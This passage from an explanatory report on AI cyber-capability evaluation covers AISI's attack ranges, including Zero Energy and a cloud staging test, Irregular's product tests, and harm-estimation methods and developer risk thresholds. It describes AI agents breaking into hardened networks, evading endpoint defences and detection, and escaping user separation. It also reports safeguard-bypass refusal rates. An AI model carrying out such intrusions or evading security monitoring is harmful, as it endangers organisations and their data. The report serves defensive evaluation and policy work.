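| Zero Energy | Present, but at least two months out of date | Present, with an accidental gap | Automatic only |
| Irregular's product tests | Current products | Whatever the product enforces | Separate evasion tasks |
| AISI's own cloud | As on the real platform | As on the real platform, mistakes included | Two monitoring systems |

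The table has no column for separate-channel checks because none of the published descriptions mentions an employee who could refuse a request. The closest thing to such a test was accidental. In AISI's July incident, the agent failed to persuade a real open-source maintainer to approve malicious code.

### AISI's first two ranges

The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also describes Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both scenarios, the model starts with access to the network, so neither tests whether it could break in.

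AISI allowed each run up to 100 million tokens, meaning the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, not the session tokens described earlier. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the May results.

| Published | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 runs | Not solved |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |
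| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 runs | Not reported |

Ten runs per version are too few to measure a small improvement. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would give the newer one at least six of the nine successes in their 20 runs about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely.

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly finishing The Last Ones on average, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

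AISI warned that these ranges were easier than many real networks. They had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. A model could try hundreds of passwords in a minute and score the same as one that avoided triggering them. In April, AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

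### Zero Energy, a hardened network

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder test. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

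Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main defences. The company's Windows systems are split into separate domains for office work, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for privileged tasks, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic. The machines also run endpoint protection software, which automatically blocks suspicious programs.

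The model started on a machine with network access but no login. AISI told it to obtain the credential of the research domain's built-in administrator and gave it no further guidance.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

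The two Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about the defences, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It would also matter in a real attack, since the FortiGate attacker usually moved on when an exploit failed.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 runs, which suggests that it would succeed there at least 78% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). Because every run attacked the same network, the results don't measure what share of hardened networks the model could beat.

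GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is some evidence that hardening helps, because the same model had nearly finished The Last Ones. But the two ranges differ in more than their defences, so the comparison doesn't show which control stopped it, and the next model got past that control.

### What Zero Energy left out

A mistake in the range's router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services and domain controllers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI describes this as starting from assumed compromise. Zero Energy is therefore weak evidence about getting into a hardened company, but better evidence about what happens once an intruder is inside.

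A model cannot create a network route where none exists, but this network had a route that its specialists did not know about, even though they had spent months on it with a government agency reviewing their work. Most companies have more machines and less time to check them.

AISI had to switch off the Windows feature that keeps stored login secrets in a protected area because it did not work well on simulated machines. Had it been on, the models might have found fewer credentials to reuse before the last step. The feature might not have stopped the last step itself, because it doesn't protect a domain controller's store of passwords.

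The range had no human or AI security team, so its results cannot show whether the models would have escaped notice. However, a team that noticed the attack and cut off the attacker's machine within five hours would have stopped all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs. That is far longer than the 29 minutes in CrowdStrike's figures, although those cover only an intruder's first move. Hardening may therefore be useful even when it fails to stop an attack, because it gives slower defences time to work.

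That time is getting shorter. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 64% less time than GPT-6 Astra's. An attacker could also run several agents in parallel, though an agent that had to avoid alerts might need longer.

Some omissions made the range harder to attack than a real company. It had no employees to deceive, no old programs that needed exceptions, and no forgotten accounts left over from earlier years. It was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies today. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the range may be more secure than many working networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. Haigh still thinks it possible, and "perhaps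 likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

AISI also tested the models without the safeguards OpenAI applies to public versions. OpenAI says that in its tests of attempts to bypass these safeguards, the released Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes the public model harder to misuse, but safeguards offer little protection once an open-weight model has the same skills. In July, AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, and that their refusals hardly interfered with testing. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027.

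Few other published tests include defences. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, describes an open set of ranges whose machines run security software. It found that models could complete some of the attacks and alter their malicious code to get past that software. Like Zero Energy, it provides evidence about automatic defences but not about people who investigate alerts.

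### Current products

Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on real products, each with a specific security goal. Some required finding a new flaw, while others could be solved by exploiting a known flaw in a realistic setup. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
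| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones, so Irregular's predictions are an imperfect guide to which challenges are difficult for models. The zeros in the last row suggest a real limit, but Irregular does not say how many elite challenges there were.

GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a widely used database program that let an attacker run commands, but only with that program's rights. It also found a flaw on an up-to-date phone that let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. Least privilege depends on software that can have flaws of its own, so a model that finds such a flaw may get past permissions even when they are set correctly.

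GPT-6 Astra also took control of the JavaScript engine in a common browser. As in Anthropic's Firefox tests, it did not have to get past the browser's sandbox.

In Irregular's short, single-skill tasks, GPT-6 Astra hardly improved on GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, with an average success rate of 52% compared with 51%. Its average reached 100% in both network attacks and exploitation, up from 94% and 85%. If an attack needed five independent evasions, each with a 52% chance of success, only about 4% of attempts would go unnoticed throughout (0.52^5). This is only a rough estimate, because real steps are not independent and the whole set has only 22 tasks. Still, the results suggest that tests without detection leave out the part of an attack where current models are weakest.

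Irregular concluded that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", but AISI found that the same model beat a hardened network in every completed run. The most likely explanation is that they mean different things by "hardened". The model may be unable to find a flaw in a single well-built product, but a network has many products and settings, and a model can combine small weaknesses in several of them. OpenAI's definition of its highest cyber risk level also uses the word, so it matters which kind of target a test used.

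### AISI's own cloud

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week test on a staging copy of the institute's research platform. Engineers use staging copies to try out changes before they reach real users. This one held no real data, but its defences and detection systems matched those of the real platform.

AISI assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine. The test therefore measured whether permissions would confine an intruder who had stolen a researcher's account, and it did not cover login security.

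An AI agent found a previously unknown flaw in how AISI's research platform separated its users. It combined five steps to gain extra permissions and reach other researchers' work and data, without those researchers having to click or approve anything. One model found the attack for less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the flaw.

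Models that only read the platform's source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of the reported flaws were minor or impossible to exploit. This method was the easiest to start but took the most staff time, because experienced engineers had to sort through the reports. An agent that has to carry out the attack on a running system gives much clearer evidence, because engineers can check whether it reached the data.

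A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event, but a more advanced system, with sensors on the machines, flagged repeated attempts to take on other credentials and some unexpected network traffic. AISI does not report whether those alerts came before the agent reached the data, or how quickly staff would have responded. An attacker who knew about the sensors might have behaved less aggressively.

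### How to measure what a control adds

None of these tests shows how much protection any single control gives. Evaluators could find out by running the same attack on the same network with the control on and with it off:

Effect of a control = success rate without it − success rate with it

Zero Energy could support several such comparisons. AISI could fix the router, update the patches or add a security team while changing nothing else. It already plans to strengthen the network's isolation and to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Comparing the two positions would separate the difficulty of getting in from the difficulty of moving around inside.

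Evaluators also need to count successes at each stage. In April, Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office systems, so the test showed little about its ability to attack the industrial part. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that success rates for whole attacks can hide progress on single steps that would already help a human attacker.

The table uses invented figures for 40 runs in each of four setups.

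| Runs that reach each stage | No controls | Prompt patching | Separate administrator accounts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter a server | 40 | 12 | 40 | 12 |
| Obtain an administrator's credentials | 36 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| Control the domain | 34 | 10 | 6 | 1 |

Patching and separate accounts look about equally useful in the last row, but the other rows show that they stop attackers at different stages. Patching keeps most attackers out, though 10 of the 12 who get in still take over the domain. Separate accounts keep nobody out, but only six of the 40 who get in take over the domain. A company that already patches quickly should therefore work on its accounts next.

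Detection should count as a failure for the attacker, provided that somebody would respond in time. A run would then succeed only if:

time to reach the goal < time until detection + time until defenders respond

Suppose an agent sets off an alert after two hours and the security team needs another three to isolate the machine. The agent then has five hours in total to finish, and none of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy finished that quickly. Some of those runs would have succeeded against a team that responds only on the next working day. Evaluators could publish results for several response times, and companies could look up the result for the response time closest to their own.

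The test network also needs ordinary activity. If the attacker is the only one using it, every unusual event is part of the attack, so detection looks easier than it would be on a real network. Simulated employees who log in, copy files and forget their passwords would produce false alarms, and evaluators could count how many the defenders had to investigate for each real alert.

Testing separate-channel checks requires real people. Volunteers could handle genuine and false payment requests, some with a strict call-back rule and some without, while an AI system tries to talk them out of calling. The test would measure the share of calls they skip.

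All these comparisons require more runs than evaluators usually do. To have an 80% chance of detecting a control that cuts the success rate from 60% to 30%, they would need about 42 runs with the control and 42 without. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, those 84 runs would cost about $14,000 in model time, which is little compared with the cost of five months of specialists' work on the range. Evaluators could spread the 84 runs over all eight on-off combinations of three controls, so that each run counted towards three comparisons. They would learn the average effect of each control, but would need more runs to find out whether two controls work better together.

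### When tests understate a model

A model may fail because the test stopped too early. AISI limits its short tasks to 2.5 million tokens each so that it can compare new models with old ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so the same limit would have stopped that run after about 3% of those tokens.

On AISI's first two ranges, performance rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens and did not level off, so going from 10 million tokens to 100 million helped roughly as much as going from one million to 10 million. Attackers who spend more on tokens than the evaluators did could therefore get further with the same model.

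The program that connects a model to its tools also affects its scores. AISI uses a simple one for its short tasks and says a better one would raise the scores. It regards its published results on Zero Energy as a minimum and says that better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could improve them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

These limits matter more for interpreting failures than successes. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes show that it can beat Zero Energy under the test's conditions, regardless of what a larger budget would allow, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show only that it could not do so with the budget and tools it had. Evaluators can learn more from a failure by raising the budget until the model stops getting further, and by publishing how far it got at each budget. If the model was still advancing when its tokens ran out, the defences had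 delayed it but not yet stopped it.

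## Estimating harm from test results

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes on Zero Energy do not show how much harm attackers would do with such a model. To estimate that harm, Google DeepMind has proposed a method for estimating how much cheaper AI makes an attack, and SaferAI has proposed one for estimating how much more damage attackers would do in a year with AI.

### The cost of each step

Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind assume that high costs keep most people from attempting sophisticated attacks. Finding a zero-day can take an expert months, so few groups try. If AI makes the search much cheaper, more groups can try. The researchers propose estimating the cost of the same set of attacks with each new model, much as a statistics office measures inflation by pricing the same basket of goods every year.

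The method has four stages:

1. Choose typical attack chains. The researchers picked seven types that were common, harmful and likely to become easier with AI, including phishing, malware, zero-day attacks and flooding a website with traffic.
2. Find the bottlenecks in each chain.
3. Test the model on tasks that resemble those bottlenecks, and compare its time and success rate with those of people or ordinary tools.
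4. Combine the results into a score for how far the model cuts the cost of each chain.

To check which steps were bottlenecks, the researchers asked ten of Google's attack specialists to estimate how much work and money a typical Google expert would need to repeat each step of 13 well-known attacks without AI. The attacks dated from 2010 onwards and included the WannaCry ransomware. The researchers valued a year of work at $500,000 and called a step a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

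| Step | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the malicious code | 9 | 36% |
| Researching the target | 7 | 19% |
| Pursuing the aim of the attack | 5 | 18% |
| Triggering the exploit | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the code | 4 | 8% |
| Controlling it remotely | 3 | 6% |
| Installing a lasting foothold | 2 | 3% |

These shares limit how much AI can save at any one step. If preparing the code became free, an average attack would still cost 64% as much as before, so the same budget would cover about 1.6 times as many attacks (1 ÷ 0.64). If research on the target also became free, the same budget would cover about 2.2 times as many (1 ÷ 0.45).

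A single attack can distort such averages. Pursuing the aim cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 excluding SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage operation that reached its victims through a software company's updates.

A more basic problem is that the survey measures what attackers spend but not how often they fail. All 13 attacks succeeded, so the survey would not show a control that reliably stops attacks. For example, a call-back to a supplier costs a fraudster almost nothing but may defeat most frauds.

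The paper's model scores are out of date. The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges. It did best at avoiding detection, with a 40% success rate, and worst at exploiting flaws, with about 6%. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was far better at exploiting flaws than at avoiding detection. The tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that evaluators should look for the bottlenecks again with each new generation of models.

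The DeepMind method also covers only the cost of attacks. It does not estimate how many more attacks would occur if they became cheaper, or how much damage they would do.

### The four-factor formula

Murray and colleagues, the SaferAI researchers, estimate the damage itself. For each kind of attack, they multiply four factors:

Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

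Suppose 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. Of the 1,000 attempts, 20 succeed, and the victims lose $1 million. Each row in the table adds one change to the row above.

| Change | Attempts per attacker | Success | Damage per success | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2% | $50,000 | $1 million |
| AI allows ten times as many attempts | 100 | 2% | $50,000 | $10 million |
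| A control cuts the success rate by 90% | 100 | 0.2% | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Another control halves the damage | 100 | 0.2% | $25,000 | $0.5 million |

Separate-channel checks and patching mainly lower the probability that an attack succeeds. Permissions can lower either that probability or the damage, depending on what the attacker wants. An intruder who needs the whole network for a ransomware attack fails if least privilege confines them to one server. A thief who will take any customer data still succeeds on that server, but steals less. Analysts therefore have to define success before they add permissions to the formula, or they may count the same benefit twice.

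Controls can also reduce the number of attempts, because attackers abandon methods that don't pay. Suppose the attacker gains everything the victim loses, and a successful attack yields $50,000. If controls cut the chance of success from 2% to 0.2%, the average value of an attempt falls from $1,000 to $100. An attacker who spends $200 on each attempt would then give up. But the website campaign of October 2026 cost only about $4 per site, and an attacker with costs that low would continue. Cheap AI agents therefore make good defences less of a deterrent, even if the agents are no better at getting past them.

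### More attackers with less skill

AI may also increase the number of attackers. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, July 2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier writes that computers have separated the ability to do something from the skill it used to require. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. This was partly bravado, but breaking into systems took skill then. Ready-made tools later let people attack systems they didn't understand, and AI now lets them do so with only brief instructions.

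Schneier also expects these newcomers to show less restraint. Doctors know how to poison people, but they absorb a code of ethics during their long training. Someone who gets a dangerous ability from a model skips that training and the ethics it teaches. Schneier doubts that developers' safeguards will help for long, because people can share open models that have none.

The essay gives no figures, and more attackers would not necessarily cause proportionally more harm. Suppose 900 newcomers join the 100 attackers in the starting example and make as many attempts each, but succeed only 0.5% of the time. They would add $2.25 million of harm (900 × 10 × 0.005 × $50,000), raising the total from $1 million to $3.25 million. If they succeeded as often as the original attackers, the total would be $10 million.

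Even that may be too high, because newcomers compete for the same easy targets. Organisations with weak defences therefore have the most reason to worry about Schneier's argument, especially those that skilled attackers had never considered worth the effort.

### SaferAI's nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues applied the formula to nine attack scenarios. They chose attacks that are common or realistic and that AI seemed likely to help with. They rated attackers on a five-level scale, from amateurs to the most capable states.

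| Attacker level | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and business email compromise |
| 2 | Data theft with bought credentials; theft of credentials for resale |
| 3 | Flooding a company's systems with traffic; ransomware at a small company; ransomware at a large company |
| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site; sabotage of a large one |
| 5 | Espionage |

The pairs of small and large targets let the researchers check whether AI helps attackers move up to bigger, better-defended victims.

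For each scenario, the researchers first estimated the harm without AI from published statistics, past cases and an expert's review. To estimate how the factors would change as models improved, they used two benchmarks, or sets of test tasks, to represent a model's ability. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts what each factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve every task up to a given point in the ranking.

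The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The scenario of ransomware at a small company has ten factors, each paired with five tasks, so each expert had to make 50 estimates for that scenario alone. For each estimate, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The group then discussed its reasons online, and everyone estimated again.

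The human panel covered only that scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

A simulation then combined the estimates. In each run, it picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplied the values. Many runs gave a range of possible yearly losses. Each run used only one expert because a person's answers may be linked. For example, someone who expects AI to attract many new attackers may also expect each attacker to attack more often.

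Multiplying best guesses would be simpler than running a simulation, but it could underestimate the harm, because people tend to give the most likely value, which can be far below the average. Suppose 99% of successful attacks cost $10,000 and 1% cost $5 million. The most likely cost is $10,000, but the average is $59,900, about six times as high. The researchers warn that their simulation may still underestimate rare disasters, because experts find it hard to judge how likely and how large these would be.

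### What the models found

The researchers estimated harm for AI as of October 2025 and for a hypothetical model that could solve every benchmark task. The 2025 AI increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. The hypothetical model raised the estimates much further. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI, and no single factor explained most of the increase.

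The evidence was mixed on whether AI helps attackers move up to bigger targets. In the ransomware scenarios, successful attacks rose sharply against small companies but only modestly against large ones. However, the hypothetical model drew more attackers to large infrastructure sites.

Estimated harm fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware at large companies, partly because Claude judged that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Claude's ranges were also narrower than those in the estimates without AI, which removed some of the rare, very high losses and lowered the average. These two results are therefore poor evidence that AI makes such attacks less harmful.

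Human experts and Claude both estimated harm for one scenario, and their totals sometimes differed by more than tenfold. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Three of the four factors are quantities, so these differences multiply. If all three were 70% lower, the estimated harm would be about 37 times lower (1 ÷ 0.3³). The human estimates may also be wrong, since nobody can yet check them against real losses.

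The benchmarks are a weak guide to some of the scenarios. Neither measures persuasion, so the phishing estimates depend partly on how well a model solves hacking challenges.

At least some attackers can make far more attempts with AI. In 2026, one attacker entered at least 440 PaperCut servers in three days, and another tried more than 1,200 websites. These cases cast doubt on the finding that the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause of extra harm. Claude had expected the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure to hold attackers back.

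Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They think the results can help with comparisons, such as which risks to tackle first. They published the figures so that other experts could identify which ones they dispute.

### Why accurate inputs can still mislead

An estimate that covers only one kind of attack can overstate a control's benefit, because attackers may switch to a method that the control doesn't block. Suppose the 100 attackers in the starting example exploit a software flaw, and patching it promptly cuts their success rate from 2% to 0.2%. By the formula, harm falls from $1 million to $100,000. But if the attackers can switch to a phone fraud that works 1.5% of the time and pays as well, harm falls only to $750,000.

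Switching to a new method takes effort, and some attackers would lack the skill for it. AI may make switching easier by supplying that skill. Murray and colleagues model one method per scenario, and say that analysts will have to keep updating such models as attackers and defenders adapt. An estimate of a control's benefit would be more accurate if it covered every method available to the same group of attackers.

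Estimates can also be too low if the same organisations lack several controls. Suppose an attack works only where two controls are missing, and each is missing at 20% of organisations. If the gaps were independent, 4% of organisations would be vulnerable (0.20 × 0.20), but if the same understaffed organisations lacked both controls, 20% would be vulnerable. With three such controls, the figures would be 0.8% and 20%, a 25-fold difference.

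The conditional probabilities in the SaferAI method can allow for this. But the experts who estimate them need to know how weaknesses cluster, and Murray and colleagues found little public data on how success rates vary with a target's defences. The effect of a new control also depends on who adopts it, because the number of vulnerable organisations does not change if only well-protected ones do.

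Sharing a supplier can concentrate losses in a few years, even if the expected loss stays the same. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 2% chance a year of a break-in that costs $50,000. Their combined expected loss is $1 million a year. If the break-ins are independent, between 10 and 30 companies will have one in almost every year, for a total loss of $0.5 million to $1.5 million. Now suppose the only danger is a break-in at a supplier they all use, which also has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost every company $50,000. The expected loss is still $1 million a year, but the companies will lose nothing in about 49 years out of 50 and $50 million in the other.

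An insurer or a government would prepare very differently for these two cases. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a given amount, which would distinguish them. Analysts also need to count every victim. If they treated the supplier break-in as one success costing $50,000, they would estimate an expected loss of $1,000 instead of $1 million. The Salesloft Drift theft, which may have affected more than 700 organisations, shows that a supplier break-in with many victims is realistic.

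### Adding defences to the model

Murray and colleagues leave out how defenders might respond to AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes including defences as variables in a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram that links each variable to those it affects and gives a probability for each of the variable's possible states. When new evidence changes one probability, software updates the rest. SaferAI's formula also runs as a Bayesian network, but its variables describe the attack.

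The Berkeley paper uses phishing as its example. The chance that an employee opens a malicious email depends on variables describing the attacker, such as how well the AI writes, and variables describing defences, such as email filtering. The paper suggests several kinds of evidence on defences, including how much accuracy filters lose against personalised messages, whether retraining staff helps, and how quickly an organisation contains an attack. It also suggests estimating how likely organisations are to apply each defence properly, given its cost.

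A small network with invented figures shows how this works. The table gives the chance that an employee opens a malicious email.

| Message | With a working filter | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 5% |
| Expert quality | 4% | 20% |

Suppose half of all malicious messages are expert quality and 70% of employees have a working filter. Employees then open 5.5% of the messages. If AI makes every message expert quality, the figure rises to 8.8%. If every employee then gets a working filter, it falls to 4%, which is below the 5.5% from before AI improved the messages.

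A company can also use the network to infer the likely causes of an outcome. In the original case, 30% of employees have no working filter, but they account for 68% of the malicious emails opened (3.75 ÷ 5.5). An employee who opened a malicious email therefore probably had no working filter.

The Berkeley network is a sketch without measured probabilities. The phishing example also ends when the employee opens the email, before login checks, permissions or a call-back could prevent a loss. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning test results into probabilities. They also warn that security companies' reports may exaggerate threats, and that the network's structure and numbers would both need ongoing revision.

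Researchers could extend the network to handle some of the problems that distort simpler estimates. A variable for an organisation's security budget could affect several controls at once, which would represent clustered weaknesses. A variable for a shared supplier could link many victims. Researchers would still have to find data for those links.

### How developers set their thresholds

AI companies publish thresholds at which a model needs further assessment, stronger safeguards or limits on its release. The table paraphrases the cyber thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from the documents that Jackson and colleagues compared in January 2026. Companies revise these documents, and Anthropic replaced its version in February 2026.

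| Developer | What the model can do | Does the wording count defences? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Remove obstacles to attacking at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws | Yes for whole attacks, no for finding flaws |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Build working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and run new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Yes, through "hardened" |
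| Anthropic | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-days or running large intrusions that are hard to detect | Only detection, as part of one example |
| Google | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Indirectly, since expected harm depends on defences |

Google's threshold is closest to SaferAI's formula because it refers to expected harm, but does not give an amount. Meta is the most specific about defences. One of its thresholds is the automated takeover of a company network protected by best practices such as full patching and multi-factor authentication.

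The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all four companies, reports that capability thresholds are the most common kind. Capability is easier to measure than risk, which requires uncertain estimates about future attacks. A developer can test a model's capability before releasing it, without guessing how quickly hospitals will patch their systems. Leaving defences out of the threshold also prevents a company from justifying a release by assuming that potential victims are well protected.

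One reason to count defences is that the same capability can do very different amounts of harm depending on, for example, how many systems are patched. Murray and colleagues also object that a developer that measures only capability cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce harm, or whether they are enough.

A threshold based on hardened targets can miss models that fail against those targets but may still do great damage to weaker ones. The FortiGate attacker got into more than 600 devices by guessing passwords, then failed on well-maintained networks. The Frontier Model Forum also finds little agreement on what counts as security best practice, so two developers could test the same model and disagree about whether it had reached the threshold.

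Most thresholds focus on help for people with little or moderate skill, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that they rarely cover what highly skilled, well-funded groups could do. The Forum also leaves open how to weigh a small amount of help for very many beginners against a large amount for one group. Under the four-factor formula, having ten times as many attackers adds the same expected harm as ten times the damage per attack.

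Thresholds also depend on what developers compare a new model with. Jackson and colleagues criticise comparing it with existing AI models, because growing danger can then look normal. If each of five successive models increased harm by 20% over the one before, no single increase would look dramatic, but harm would rise to about 2.5 times its original level (1.2⁵). Comparing every model with attackers who have no AI would show the total increase. Some developers have also tried numerical thresholds. The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a doubling of an attacker's productivity, but the company later removed that threshold.

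For now, capability is probably a better trigger for safeguards than estimated harm, because harm estimates can differ more than tenfold depending on who makes them. The estimates are more useful for choosing which safeguards to use. If most of the extra harm would come from more attempts, a developer could limit how much each customer can use the model. If it would come from faster exploits for newly patched flaws, the developer could give defenders access first, so they have time to install the patches.
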